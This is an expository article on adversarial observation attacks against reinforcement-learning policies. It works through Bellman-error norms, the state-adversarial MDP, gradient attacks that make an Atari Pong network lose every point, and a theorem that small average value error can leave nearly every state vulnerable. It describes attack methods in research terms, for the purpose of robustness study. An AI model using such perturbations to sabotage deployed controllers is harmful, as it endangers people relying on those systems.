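# Adversarial state perturbations in reinforcement learning: near-optimal on average versus robust in a neighbourhood

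## Background: acting on an altered observation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. An adversarial state perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the observation, but not to the world itself, which an attacker picks so that the policy chooses a bad action. Researchers have known since 2017 that such changes can ruin policies that otherwise perform very well.

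### States, values and the greedy policy

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of sets of states and actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards.

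Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. In each cell it can go left or right. Leaving by the left end gives a reward of 8, and leaving by the right end gives 10. Either exit ends the episode, and every other move gives no reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9. From cell 4 the agent should go right and collect 10. From cell 1 it should go left and collect 8, because walking the whole corridor to the right exit would give a discounted reward of only 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

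The optimal action-value function, Q*(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so it covers all such comparisons.

| Cell | Q* of going left | Q* of going right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.29 | left |
| 2 | 7.2 | 8.1 | right |
| 3 | 7.29 | 9 | right |
| 4 | 8.1 | 10 | right |

These numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

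where E is the average over the possible next states s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best follow-up. Going right from cell 2 pays nothing and leads to cell 3, where the best entry is 9, so its value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

A greedy policy takes the highest-valued action in each state. A policy that is greedy with respect to Q*, the optimal action-value function, is optimal from every state, which is why much of the field tries to learn Q*. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study the setting most relevant here, which has continuous states and a finite set of actions.

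The agent does not know Q*, so it has to estimate it. After every step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. A deep Q-network (DQN) stores the estimate in a neural network that maps an observation to one number per action. The agent acts greedily on those numbers, so only their order affects what it does. For example, estimates of 80 for left and 72.9 for right in cell 1 would be very inaccurate, but the agent would still choose the best action there.

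### Errors, sets and distances

In the corridor, one can count the states in which a policy goes wrong. Joint angles and pixel brightnesses vary continuously, so there we use measure instead of a count. Measure is length on a line, area in a plane, volume in space, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. A single point on a line has measure zero. Observations can have many dimensions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked Atari policies that take in four greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, so each observation is a point in a 28,224-dimensional space.

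One can also boil the error of an estimate Q down to a single number, in more than one way. The L_p error, for a finite exponent p of at least 1, is

‖Q − Q*‖_p = ( ∫ Σ_a |Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a)|^p ds )^(1/p).

With p = 1, the Lᵖ error adds up the absolute error over all states and actions, which amounts to an average. Larger exponents give big errors more weight. The sup-norm error (p = ∞) is the largest error, ignoring sets of measure zero.

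The L_p and sup-norm errors can differ greatly when Q has a narrow spike. Suppose the states fill the interval from 0 to 1, there is a single action, and Q equals Q* except on a stretch of length w, where it is off by 1. The L_p error is then w^(1/p). For w = 0.0001, this is 0.0001 when p = 1, 0.01 when p = 2, and about 0.4 when p = 10, while the sup-norm error is 1. As w shrinks to zero, the L_p error goes to zero for any fixed finite p, but the sup-norm error stays at 1 for every w > 0.

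Distances between observations also need a norm, which is written with similar symbols but compares two vectors instead of two functions. The ε-ball around a state s is the set of all points within distance ε of s. Most work on these attacks measures distance by the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), so the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε, and every pixel may change by up to ε at the same time. The choice of norm changes what an attack looks like. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change instead (the ℓ1 norm), the best perturbation of one frame of Pong concentrated the whole allowed change in a few pixels, creating a fake ball below the real one.

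### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the attack its standard formal shape, the state-adversarial MDP or SA-MDP. (*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) credits them with the first definition of the problem.) An SA-MDP adds two things to an ordinary MDP. One is a set B(s) for each state s, containing the observations that the adversary may substitute for s; usually B(s) is the ε-ball. The other is the adversary, a function ν that picks one member ν(s) of that set. A step then goes like this:

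1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary shows the agent ν(s).
3. The agent takes the action a that its policy prescribes for ν(s).
4. The reward r(s, a) and the next state both follow from the true s.

The limit B(s) keeps the observation inaccurate but still meaningful, like a GPS reading that is a few metres out. If the adversary could show anything at all, the problem would be trivial. Zhang and colleagues also assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time, which fits an attack on a network whose parameters no longer change.

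The natural return is the return when the agent sees true observations, and the attacked return is the return when it sees altered ones. Any fixed policy has a strongest adversary, which minimizes the attacked return from every state. Finding this adversary means solving an ordinary MDP in which the attacker chooses the actions. As Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe it in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, the attacker's state is s, its action is the observation to show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding the policy that does best against its own strongest adversary is harder, and Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy that is best from every state may not exist.

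Suppose the adversary in the corridor can misreport the agent's cell by at most one. The agent knows Q* exactly and acts greedily. In cell 2 it should go right, but the adversary reports cell 1, so it goes left. When the agent is in cell 1, the adversary reports cell 2, so the agent goes right, back to cell 2, where the adversary again reports cell 1. The agent moves between the two cells forever, and its return is 0. A single misreport would only have reduced the return from 8.1 to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because the agent would have exited on the left from cell 1. The adversary cannot change the agent's action in cells 3 and 4, since going right is also optimal in every cell it can report there.

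*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this compounding along a trajectory as the complication that attacks on classifiers lack. Venkatesh and colleagues measured it on a 5 × 5 grid with a gold cell worth 10, a bomb cell worth −10 and a penalty of 1 per step. Ordinary Q-learning agents returned 7.35 on average over 500 independent training runs. They returned about −612 against attackers that had learned to mislead such agents and could shift the reported cell by one. The bomb subtracts only 10, so most of that loss must come from step penalties. Episodes were capped at 1,000 steps, and the agent spent much of that time wandering without reaching either cell.

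### What the attacker leaves alone

In this threat model (what an attacker can do and know), the attacker does harm only by influencing which action the agent chooses. Other attacks target other parts of the process. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts robustness problems by whether the uncertainty is in the observation, the action, the transitions or the reward. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks in much the same way.

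An attack on the dynamics changes which state an action leads to. The agent sees the true state, but, for example, its leg is heavier or the floor more slippery than in training. Robust MDPs, an older line of theory, model this case. An attack on actions alters the policy's command before it reaches the motors. Tampering with rewards does its damage during training, because a finished policy no longer uses the reward to choose actions. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* therefore classes it with corrupted training data rather than with test-time weaknesses. The SA-MDP attack, as Zhang and colleagues study it, targets a trained policy and leaves the rewards and transition rule unchanged.

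Adversarial perturbations also differ from ordinary sensor noise. A partially observable MDP, the standard model of an agent with imperfect sensors, draws each observation from a fixed probability distribution that depends on the state. An adversary looks for the observation that most harms the agent's policy, so the distribution would have to change with the policy.

Attacks vary widely in how much the attacker must know. White-box attacks use the network's parameters, which a black-box attacker does not have. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker starts with only recordings of safe runs of the task. It trains a stand-in policy on them, uses that policy to search for harmful perturbations, and sends the robot's controller no queries beyond its normal operation.

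### A perfect player that loses every point

Researchers had already found that tiny, carefully computed changes to an image make classifiers mislabel it. In February 2017, Huang and colleagues became the first to apply this method to trained reinforcement-learning policies at test time (an earlier technical report had dealt with interference during training). They trained policies for four Atari games using DQN and two algorithms that learn a policy directly, TRPO and A3C, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, this method computes whether brightening or darkening would do more to turn the network away from its highest-ranked action, then shifts the pixel by ε in that direction.

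On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level and disappears when the image is stored. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. In most of the games, perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed on one network also significantly harmed a network trained with another algorithm.

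Random perturbations reduce a policy's reward far less than adversarial perturbations of the same size. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found crafted perturbations an order of magnitude more effective than random noise. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an ordinary policy earned a reward of about 3,168 without perturbations, 2,915 under random perturbations and 734 under the strongest attack within the same bound. Testing a policy with random sensor noise is therefore a poor way to predict how much an adversary can reduce its reward.

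Zhang and colleagues trained a standard DQN on Pong, where scores range from −21, for losing every point, to 21. It scored 21.0 in each of 50 episodes. They then changed each pixel by at most 1/255, a single brightness level, and chose the changes with projected gradient descent, which takes ten small steps per frame instead of the fast gradient sign method's one large step. Under this attack, the same network scored −21.0 in every episode.

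In the corridor, misreporting the position by one cell is a large change because there are only four cells, and cells 1 and 2 call for different actions, so even exact knowledge of Q* was no protection. In Pong, changing the brightness by one level does not move the ball or the paddle. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an attack on a DQN that changes the network's choice but not the optimal action. A policy greedy with respect to Q* would have acted correctly on both the original and the altered frame.

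That puts the fault in the learned estimate, even though the same estimate was good enough for flawless play. DQN training also aims at the right function, Q*. It reduces the Bellman error, the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, averaged over the transitions that the agent has collected, and an estimate with no mismatch anywhere would be Q*. Li and colleagues asked why training towards the optimal policy produces a policy that breaks so easily, and they investigated the averaging as a possible cause.

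## Near-optimal on average: what a small value error guarantees

Suppose training has brought the L_p error ‖Q − Q*‖_p down to a small number δ. The number of states in which the greedy policy of Q chooses wrongly depends on both δ and how far apart the action values are. The policy's return also depends on how often the agent visits each state. A small δ alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy chooses correctly in nearly every state or earns nearly the best possible return.

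### From average error to wrong choices

Write e(s) for the largest error |Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| of any action in state s, and m(·) for the measure of a set of states. If e(s) exceeds t on some set, each state in that set contributes more than t^p to the integral in the L_p error, and the whole integral is only δ^p. So

m(e > t) ≤ (δ/t)^p.

By Markov's inequality, if δ = 0.01, the states with an error above 0.1 have measure at most 0.1 when p = 1 and at most 0.01 when p = 2.

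An error affects the policy only if it changes which action ranks first. The action gap of a state is the difference in Q* between the best action and the best suboptimal one. In cell 1 of the corridor, for example, it is 8 − 7.29 = 0.71. For a suboptimal action to overtake the best one, the errors on those two actions must add up to at least the gap, so one of them must be at least half the gap. Let S_sub, the suboptimal set, contain the states where the greedy policy picks a suboptimal action even though it observes the true state. For any threshold t, a state in S_sub either has a gap of at most 2t or has an error above t. Therefore

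m(S_sub) ≤ m(gap ≤ 2t) + (δ/t)^p.

Since t is free, one can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. Li and colleagues use an MDP that makes a good example. Its states fill the interval from −1 to 1, it has two actions, and the gap in state s is greater than 2k|s| for a constant k > 0. Only states within t/k of zero can have a gap of 2t or less, and they cover a length of at most 2t/k. For p = 1 this gives

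m(S_sub) ≤ 2t/k + δ/t,

which is smallest at t = √(kδ/2), where it equals 2√(2δ/k). With k = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the greedy policy is wrong on a length of at most 0.028 out of 2, or 1.4% of the states. Because of the square root, the error has to fall by a factor of four to halve the bound.

If the gap is exactly 2k|s|, no argument can improve on the square root. Errors do the most damage near zero, where the actions are nearly tied. Reversing the actions' order on a stretch of length m centred on zero takes a total error of km²/2, so an L_1 error of δ can reverse it on a stretch of length √(2δ/k), which is half the bound above. Bounding the L_p error for larger p gives a better guarantee, of order δ^(p/(p+1)). With the sup norm, Li and colleagues get a bound of 2δ/k.

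All of this assumes that small gaps between action values are rare. Suppose one action is better than the other by 0.0001 in every state. An error of 0.0001 can then make the greedy policy wrong everywhere, although each wrong choice lowers the value by only 0.0001. To find the total loss, one has to follow the policy over time.

### From wrong choices to lost return

Let V*(s) be the return from state s under an optimal policy and V^π(s) the return under the policy π. Let c(s) be the return lost by taking π's action once in s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the highest Q* value in s minus the Q* value of π's action, so it is zero outside S_sub.

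In its first state s₀, the policy loses c(s₀) through its choice. It then arrives in some state s₁, where its remaining loss is V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁), discounted by γ. The same reasoning applies in s₁, then in s₂, and so on:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ c(s₀) + γ c(s₁) + γ² c(s₂) + … ].

This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which lecture notes such as *Performance Difference Lemma* credit to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The states on the right-hand side are those that π visits, and the losses at those states are computed from Q*.

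We can check this against the corridor attack. The adversary made the agent go left in cell 2, losing 8.1 − 7.2 = 0.9, and right in cell 1, losing 8 − 7.29 = 0.71. Starting in cell 2 and alternating forever, the agent loses 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 1.539 in each round of two steps. Each round counts 0.81 times as much as the one before, so the total loss is 1.539/(1 − 0.81) = 8.1. This equals the optimal return from cell 2, so the agent is left with 0, as it was in the attack.

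The cost of a mistake is at most twice the error, since the errors on the two actions had to make up the difference. If no error exceeds ‖Q − Q*‖∞, every cost is at most 2‖Q − Q*‖∞, and summing the discounted costs gives

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2‖Q − Q*‖∞ / (1 − γ).

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) proved this bound for finite sets of states and actions. Researchers had begun to replace tables of values with approximations, and it was unclear whether a small approximation error could lead to arbitrarily bad performance. The bound rules that out, but the factor 2/(1 − γ) can be large, reaching 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99.

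Singh and Yee also warned that a small loss can still mean failure at the task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps from the start, and γ = 0.9. The optimal value at the start is about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

In other cases the bound is far larger than the actual loss. The smallest gap in the corridor is 0.71, so an estimate that is within 0.35 of Q* everywhere ranks the actions correctly in every cell and loses nothing, while the bound allows a loss of 7. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) studied this effect on a chain of 500 states with random moves and γ = 0.95, using value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to an estimate. After k rounds, the largest error had fallen in proportion to γ^k, and the loss in return had fallen roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k). When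 the error had fallen to 1% of its initial size, the loss had therefore fallen to about 0.02% of its initial size.

Farahmand explained the difference by assuming that small gaps are rare. For two actions, the assumption is that when states are drawn from the long-run distribution of the optimal policy, the probability of a gap between 0 and t is at most a constant times t^ζ, where ζ ≥ 0. For example, ζ = 1 if the gap is proportional to |s| and states are spread evenly around zero. If the largest error is δ, mistakes happen only where the gap is at most 2δ. In this example, such states have a probability of order δ and each mistake loses at most 2δ, so the total loss is of order δ².

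### Average errors and where the agent goes

A guarantee based on the largest error is of limited use if training does not control the largest error. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, pointed out that most fitting methods, including least squares and neural networks, minimize an average error (an Lp norm with p = 1 or 2). These methods often fit well on average but badly in the worst state. Szepesvari and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, called it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to require a good approximation everywhere. They were concerned with the return on true observations, so their conclusion does not cover an adversary who can alter the observations.

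To use an average error, one has to relate the states over which it is averaged to the states the policy visits. The lemma weights each state by its discounted visits. Multiplying the weights by 1 − γ turns them into a probability distribution, d, and the loss is then the average of c(s) under d, divided by 1 − γ. Suppose that d has a density no higher than M. If the visits spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, for example, M is 1/2. A mistake of cost c(s) requires errors that add up to at least c(s), so for p = 1 the loss is at most

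Mδ / (1 − γ).

For general p, the same argument gives a bound of 2^(1−1/p) · M^(1/p) · δ/(1 − γ). If M is finite, M^(1/p) approaches 1 as p grows, so the bound approaches Singh and Yee's. With p = 1, δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.005 when the visits are spread evenly over that interval, where M = 0.5. If they are spread evenly over only a thousandth of it, M rises to 500 and the bound to 5.

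The published theorems replace M with a concentrability coefficient, which compares the distribution of future states with the distribution used to measure the error. Because nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, these coefficients usually cover the worst case over all policies. Farahmand combined such a coefficient with the assumption about gaps and obtained a loss of order δ^(p(1+ζ)/(p+ζ)). For ζ = 1, and leaving out constants, the guarantees compare as follows:

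| Error δ measured with | Measure of S_sub | Loss in return, if concentrability is finite |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | δ^(1/2) | δ |
| p = 2 | δ^(2/3) | δ^(4/3) |
| sup norm | δ | δ² |

At p = 1, the guarantee on return is no better when small gaps are rare. Overturning a gap of g takes a total error of g and loses g, so a given amount of L_1 error can do as much harm in a few states with large gaps as in many states with small ones. Larger exponents give more weight to the large errors needed to cause a large loss.

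The L_p bounds are weak when the concentrability coefficient is large. The coefficient is small when random transitions scatter the agent widely, but when transitions are deterministic, the next state is a single point, and one version of Munos's coefficient can be as large as the number of states. The L_p bound is then no more informative than one based on the largest error. A second version also accounts for the distribution of starting states, and it can stay small even in a deterministic system because different starts lead to different places. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) relaxes the requirement further by using the average of the squared density ratio instead of its maximum, so a small region that the agent visits heavily loosens the bound less. The distribution of visits must still have a density, so in a continuous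 state space no finite coefficient exists if the agent keeps returning to exactly the same point.

### Few wrong states, poor return

Li and colleagues (2025) write that a smaller suboptimal set "indicates better performance in natural environments", meaning without an attack. By the lemma, this is true only if the agent spends little of its time in the set. The MDP in their proof shows how the inference can fail.

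The agent moves along the line from −1 to 1 in steps of length h. Going right from s earns ks and going left earns −ks, so the agent always does better by moving away from zero. An agent that goes left at −1 stays there and earns k, as does one that goes right at 1. Under the optimal policy, the agent walks to the nearer end and stays there.

Li and colleagues then construct an estimate with a small L_p error whose greedy policy is wrong only on scattered intervals, whose total length can be as small as one likes. The leftmost interval starts at −1, the point where an optimal agent on the left half of the line would spend the rest of its time.

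At −1, the greedy policy goes right. It earns −k and arrives at −1 + h. Unless that point happens to lie in another wrong interval, the policy correctly goes left, earns k(1 − h), and is back at −1, where it makes the same mistake again. Summing over this endless loop gives a return from −1 of

k(γ(1 − h) − 1) / (1 − γ²).

For k = 1, γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, the return is −1, while the optimal policy gets 100. The lemma gives the same loss of 101, because one wrong step in state −1 reduces the return by about 2.01 and the agent spends slightly more than half of its discounted time there.

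Nearly every start to the left of zero leads to this trap or a similar one. From −0.5, the agent takes 50 correct steps to −1 and then loops, which reduces its return from about 89 to 28. If it lands in another wrong interval on the way, it usually loops there instead. The policy therefore does badly from almost half of all starting points, even though it is wrong on a negligible part of the line.

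If we correct the estimate only at the point −1, the agent stays there once it arrives, and its return from that point rises from −1 to 100. But a single point has measure zero, so m(S_sub), every L_p error and the sup-norm error are unchanged. Singh and Yee's bound does not have this problem because, with finitely many states, the largest error accounts for every state. A neural network computes a continuous function, so where Q* is also continuous, the network's error cannot be confined to one point, though it can be confined to a very short interval around a point where the agent settles.

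None of this contradicts Li and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the measure of sets of states, not return. The example is also easy to repair by moving the leftmost interval slightly to the right, so that it no longer contains −1, and making all the intervals short enough. From nearly every start, the agent then reaches one of the ends and stays there, and its return is nearly optimal.

When the density of visits is at most M, the agent spends at most a fraction M · m(S_sub) of its discounted time in suboptimal states. With M = 5 and m(S_sub) = 0.0001, that is 0.05%. In such a system, a small suboptimal set implies a good return unless γ is so close to 1 that rare mistakes add up to a large loss.

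The reverse inference, from a good return to a small suboptimal set, fails more easily. Suppose an agent on the line always starts to the right of zero. A policy that is correct there and wrong everywhere on the left earns the optimal return, even though S_sub covers half the line. Kakade and Langford noted that the return is insensitive to improvements in states the agent is unlikely to reach, so training on return does little to correct mistakes there. The Pong network that won every point must have acted well on the frames it received during play, but those are a tiny fraction of all possible images. An attacker can show the network other images, including altered frames that the game would never produce.

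## Suboptimal states and vulnerable states: the two sets compared

An attacker who can change an observation by at most ε can do harm in a state only if some observation within that distance leads the policy to an action that is bad in the true state. Li and colleagues compare these vulnerable states with the suboptimal states, where the policy chooses a bad action even without an attack. They prove that a policy with an arbitrarily small average value error can be suboptimal in almost no states and still be vulnerable in almost all of them.

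### Two definitions

Write g(s) for the action that the greedy policy of Q takes when it observes s, and A*(s) for the set of optimal actions in s. This set usually has one member, but it has more when actions tie. The suboptimal set is

S_sub = { s : g(s) is not in A*(s) }.

The vulnerable set is

S_adv = { s : for some s′ within ε of s, g(s′) is not in A*(s) }.

In the second definition, the agent chooses its action from the observation s′, but the true state s determines whether that action is good. If Q has a tie at some observation, g can break it by any fixed rule.

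When ε = 0, the attacker can only show the policy s itself, so S_adv equals S_sub. Increasing ε gives the attacker more observations to choose from, which can add states to S_adv but never remove them, so S_adv always contains S_sub. A change in the policy's action makes a state vulnerable only if the new action is suboptimal. In the Pong attack, for instance, a switch between two moves that both return the ball would not count.

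S_adv doesn't account for how much return a bad action loses. A state belongs to it whether the attacker can make the agent lose 0.0001 or the whole game. It also uses the same ε for every state and every coordinate of the observation. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) criticises this as unrealistic, because policies are more sensitive in some states and coordinates than in others. It proposes starting from a tolerable loss of return and working out which perturbations to allow in each state. However, a single ε makes the geometry simple when comparing S_adv with S_sub.

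### Vulnerable states surround suboptimal ones

The boundary tube consists of the states within ε of a state with a different set of optimal actions, A*. If a state s lies outside the tube, every observation s′ that the attacker can show satisfies A*(s′) = A*(s). The action g(s′) is then suboptimal in s exactly when it is suboptimal in s′, which means that s′ belongs to S_sub. So s is vulnerable if and only if a member of S_sub lies within ε of it.

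The ε-expansion of a set consists of all points within distance ε of the set. In those terms,

outside the boundary tube, S_adv = the ε-expansion of S_sub.

The two sides can differ only inside the tube, so their measures differ by at most the tube's measure, which Li and colleagues argue is very small in complex tasks.

As a check, suppose that in the four-cell corridor the attacker can misreport the agent's cell by one, and that Q ranks the actions correctly everywhere except in cell 4, where the agent goes left. S_sub is then cell 4 alone, and its expansion is cells 3 and 4. Cell 3 is vulnerable because the attacker can report cell 4, which makes the agent go left, for a value of 7.29 instead of 9. The boundary tube is cells 1 and 2, because left is best in cell 1 and right is best in cell 2. Cell 2 is also vulnerable, because the attacker can report cell 1, where going left is correct.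 The error in cell 4 does not cause this, since cell 4 is two cells away.

Inside the tube, then, a state can be vulnerable with no suboptimal state nearby. A state can also be near a suboptimal state without being vulnerable. Li and colleagues use a line from −1 to 1 where the agent should always move away from zero. A policy that goes right everywhere is wrong in every state to the left of zero. With ε = 0.01, the expansion of that set reaches 0.01 past zero on the right. But no observation can make this policy go left, so no state on the right is vulnerable.

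### A negligible set can be close to everything

A small value error, together with a condition on the action gaps, bounds the measure of S_sub. By the identity, however, vulnerability depends on the measure of the ε-expansion of S_sub, and the measure of S_sub gives no useful upper bound on the measure of that expansion.

The rational numbers (fractions) between −1 and 1 are an extreme case. We can list them in a sequence and cover the first with an interval of length η/2, the second with one of length η/4, and so on, halving the length each time. The total length of the intervals is at most η, which can be as small as we like, so these rationals have measure zero. Yet every number between −1 and 1 is within ε of one of them, however small ε is, so their ε-expansion contains the whole interval from −1 to 1.

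Suppose that Q equals Q* everywhere except at the nonzero rationals, where Q ranks the worse action first. The policy is wrong only on a set of measure zero, and the L_p error of Q is zero for every p, including p = ∞. But an attacker with any positive ε can mislead the agent in every state except zero, where both actions are optimal.

A neural network can't behave like this where Q* is continuous, because its errors are never confined to single points. But the attacker doesn't need infinitely many wrong points. For ε = 0.01, the expansion of the hundred points ±0.01, ±0.03, ±0.05 and so on up to ±0.99 covers the line. Widening each point into a very short interval gives the suboptimal set a positive but still negligible measure.

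### The theorem and its proof

Li and colleagues proved the result in 2024, as the first part of their Theorem 5.1, and restated it in 2025 as part of Theorem 10. There is an MDP with the following property. Fix ε > 0. For every finite p ≥ 1 and every δ > 0, there is an estimate Q with

‖Q − Q*‖_p ≤ δ and m(S_sub) = O(δ), but m(S_adv) = m(S),

where S is the set of all states and O(δ) means at most a constant times δ. The second part of the theorem says that a small sup-norm error would rule this out in the same MDP.

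The MDP is the line from −1 to 1 described earlier, with steps of length h. At position s, the reward is ks for going right and −ks for going left. To prove that moving outwards is optimal, Li and colleagues compare an agent that always does so with any other agent that starts from the same point. At any time, the other agent is no further from zero than the outward-moving agent. An agent at position s earns at most k|s| in one step, and the outward-moving agent always earns exactly that, so the other agent never earns more.

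It follows that the optimal return V*(s) grows with the distance from zero. For s > 0, the gap between going right and going left is

2ks + γ · (V*(s + h) − V*(s − h)),

with positions beyond the ends replaced by the ends themselves. The term in brackets is positive because s + h is further from zero than s − h. The gap is therefore greater than 2ks, and it has a largest value somewhere on the line. Choose a depth H greater than that.

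We build Q by adding pits to Q*. A pit is a short interval on which Q underestimates the best action's value by H, which is enough to rank the other action first.

1. Place pits on both sides of zero, close enough together that every nonzero state has one within ε on its own side. A finite number is enough.
2. Leave Q equal to Q* everywhere else. S_sub then consists of the pits (except for the point zero, if a pit contains it). Call their total length w.
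3. Work out the error. In each pit, Q is wrong by H for one action, so ‖Q − Q*‖_p = H · w^(1/p).
4. Shorten the pits, without moving them, until w is at most (δ/H)^p. The L_p error is then at most δ.

For δ up to H, the measure of S_sub is at most (δ/H)^p ≤ δ/H. To mislead an agent in a state s > 0, the attacker shows it a point in a nearby pit to the right of zero. The agent then goes left, which is the wrong choice for every s > 0. The same argument applies to s < 0, with left and right swapped. Zero is the only state that isn't vulnerable, and a single point doesn't affect the measure.

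The proof works because the spacing of the pits depends only on ε, while their total length depends only on δ. The number of pits does not appear in the error formula. So for any finite p, we can meet both the attacker's requirement and the error bound. With p = ∞, the error stays at H however short the pits become.

Li and colleagues use n pits on each side, with width δ^p/n² and depth n^(1/p), so the pits get deeper as n grows. For p = 1 and ε = 0.01, they need a depth of more than 100, although no value of Q* exceeds 10 when k = 1 and γ = 0.9. A constant depth also works. Their proof also contains a small mistake. It gives each action an L_p error of δ, but their norm adds up the errors of both actions, which makes the total 2^(1/p) · δ. Starting with δ/2 instead of δ fixes this.

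Their theorem claims only that one such MDP exists, but the same construction works for any MDP with a bounded Q* and a compact state space, which they assume throughout. Compactness means that finitely many balls of radius ε cover the state space. Lowering the values of all the optimal actions in a tiny region around the centre of each ball makes every state outside the boundary tube vulnerable, unless all its actions are equally good. Shrinking these regions makes the L_p error of the resulting estimate arbitrarily small.

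### One estimate, worked through

With k = 1, steps of 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the gap is largest at the ends of the line. At s = 1, going right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and going left is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9.99 = 7.991, so the gap is about 2.01, and a depth of 3 is more than enough.

Suppose there are 400 pits, each 0.000001 long, centred at ±0.0025, ±0.0075, ±0.0125 and so on up to ±0.9975. The L_1 error is 400 × 0.000001 × 3 = 0.0012. The pits have a total length of 0.0004 on a line of length 2, so the policy is wrong in 0.02% of states. But every state is within 0.0025 of the centre of a pit on its own side of zero, and the attacker can reach four times as far, so every state except zero is vulnerable.

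Without an attack, the policy does very well. An agent that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.81, 0.82 and so on up to 1, where it stays. It never lands in a pit. Its discounted rewards add up to

0.8 + 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.82 + … = 8.79,

which is the optimal return. The same is true of almost every other start. The pattern of pits repeats every 0.01, which is also the length of a step, so an agent that starts outside the pits never steps into one on its way to the end of the line. The ends themselves are not in pits either, so the agent can't get trapped there. From 99.98% of starting points, the return is exactly optimal.

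Now let the attacker choose the observations. The agent is at 0.8, and the attacker shows it 0.8025. At that point Q* is 8.81 for going right and 7.05 for going left, but Q has the value of going right as 5.81. The agent goes left, earns −0.8 and arrives at 0.79. The attacker shows it 0.7925, and the agent goes left again. Step by step it walks back towards zero and earns −0.8, −0.79, −0.78 and so on. If this pattern continued forever, the return would be

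−(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.01 × (0.9 / 0.1²) = −8 + 0.9 = −7.1.

The agent reaches zero after 80 steps, and from then on the attacker keeps it moving back and forth between zero and a neighbouring point. By that time the discount factor has shrunk to about 0.0002, so later rewards barely affect the return. The attack reduces the return from about 8.8 to about −7.1.

The lowest possible return from this start is −7.1. In every state except zero, the attacker has complete control over where the agent goes, by showing it a pit to send it the wrong way or the true state to send it the right way. An agent that knew Q* exactly would still earn 8.79 from 0.8 under the same attack, because every observation the attacker could show it lies well to the right of zero, where Q* correctly ranks going right first. That agent is vulnerable only within 0.01 of zero, which is 1% of the line.

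Random noise would hardly hurt an agent that uses the flawed estimate. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a position drawn uniformly from the points within 0.01 of the true one. The pits take up 0.02% of that range, so the agent makes a mistake about once in 5,000 steps. Each mistake loses at most 2.01, and the discount weights of all steps add up to 10, so the expected loss is at most 0.0002 × 2.01 × 10, or about 0.004. The attacker, who can choose the observation, causes a loss of almost 16.

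The vulnerable share of the line rises quickly with ε, if we count the boundary tube as well as the surroundings of the pits:

| ε | States that are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 0.0001 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 40% |
| 0.0025 or more | all except zero |

When ε is below 0.0025, each pit makes a stretch about 2ε long vulnerable, and the 400 stretches do not overlap. At ε = 0.0001, the attacker can move an observation by only a hundredth of a step, yet S_adv is already 200 times as large as S_sub.

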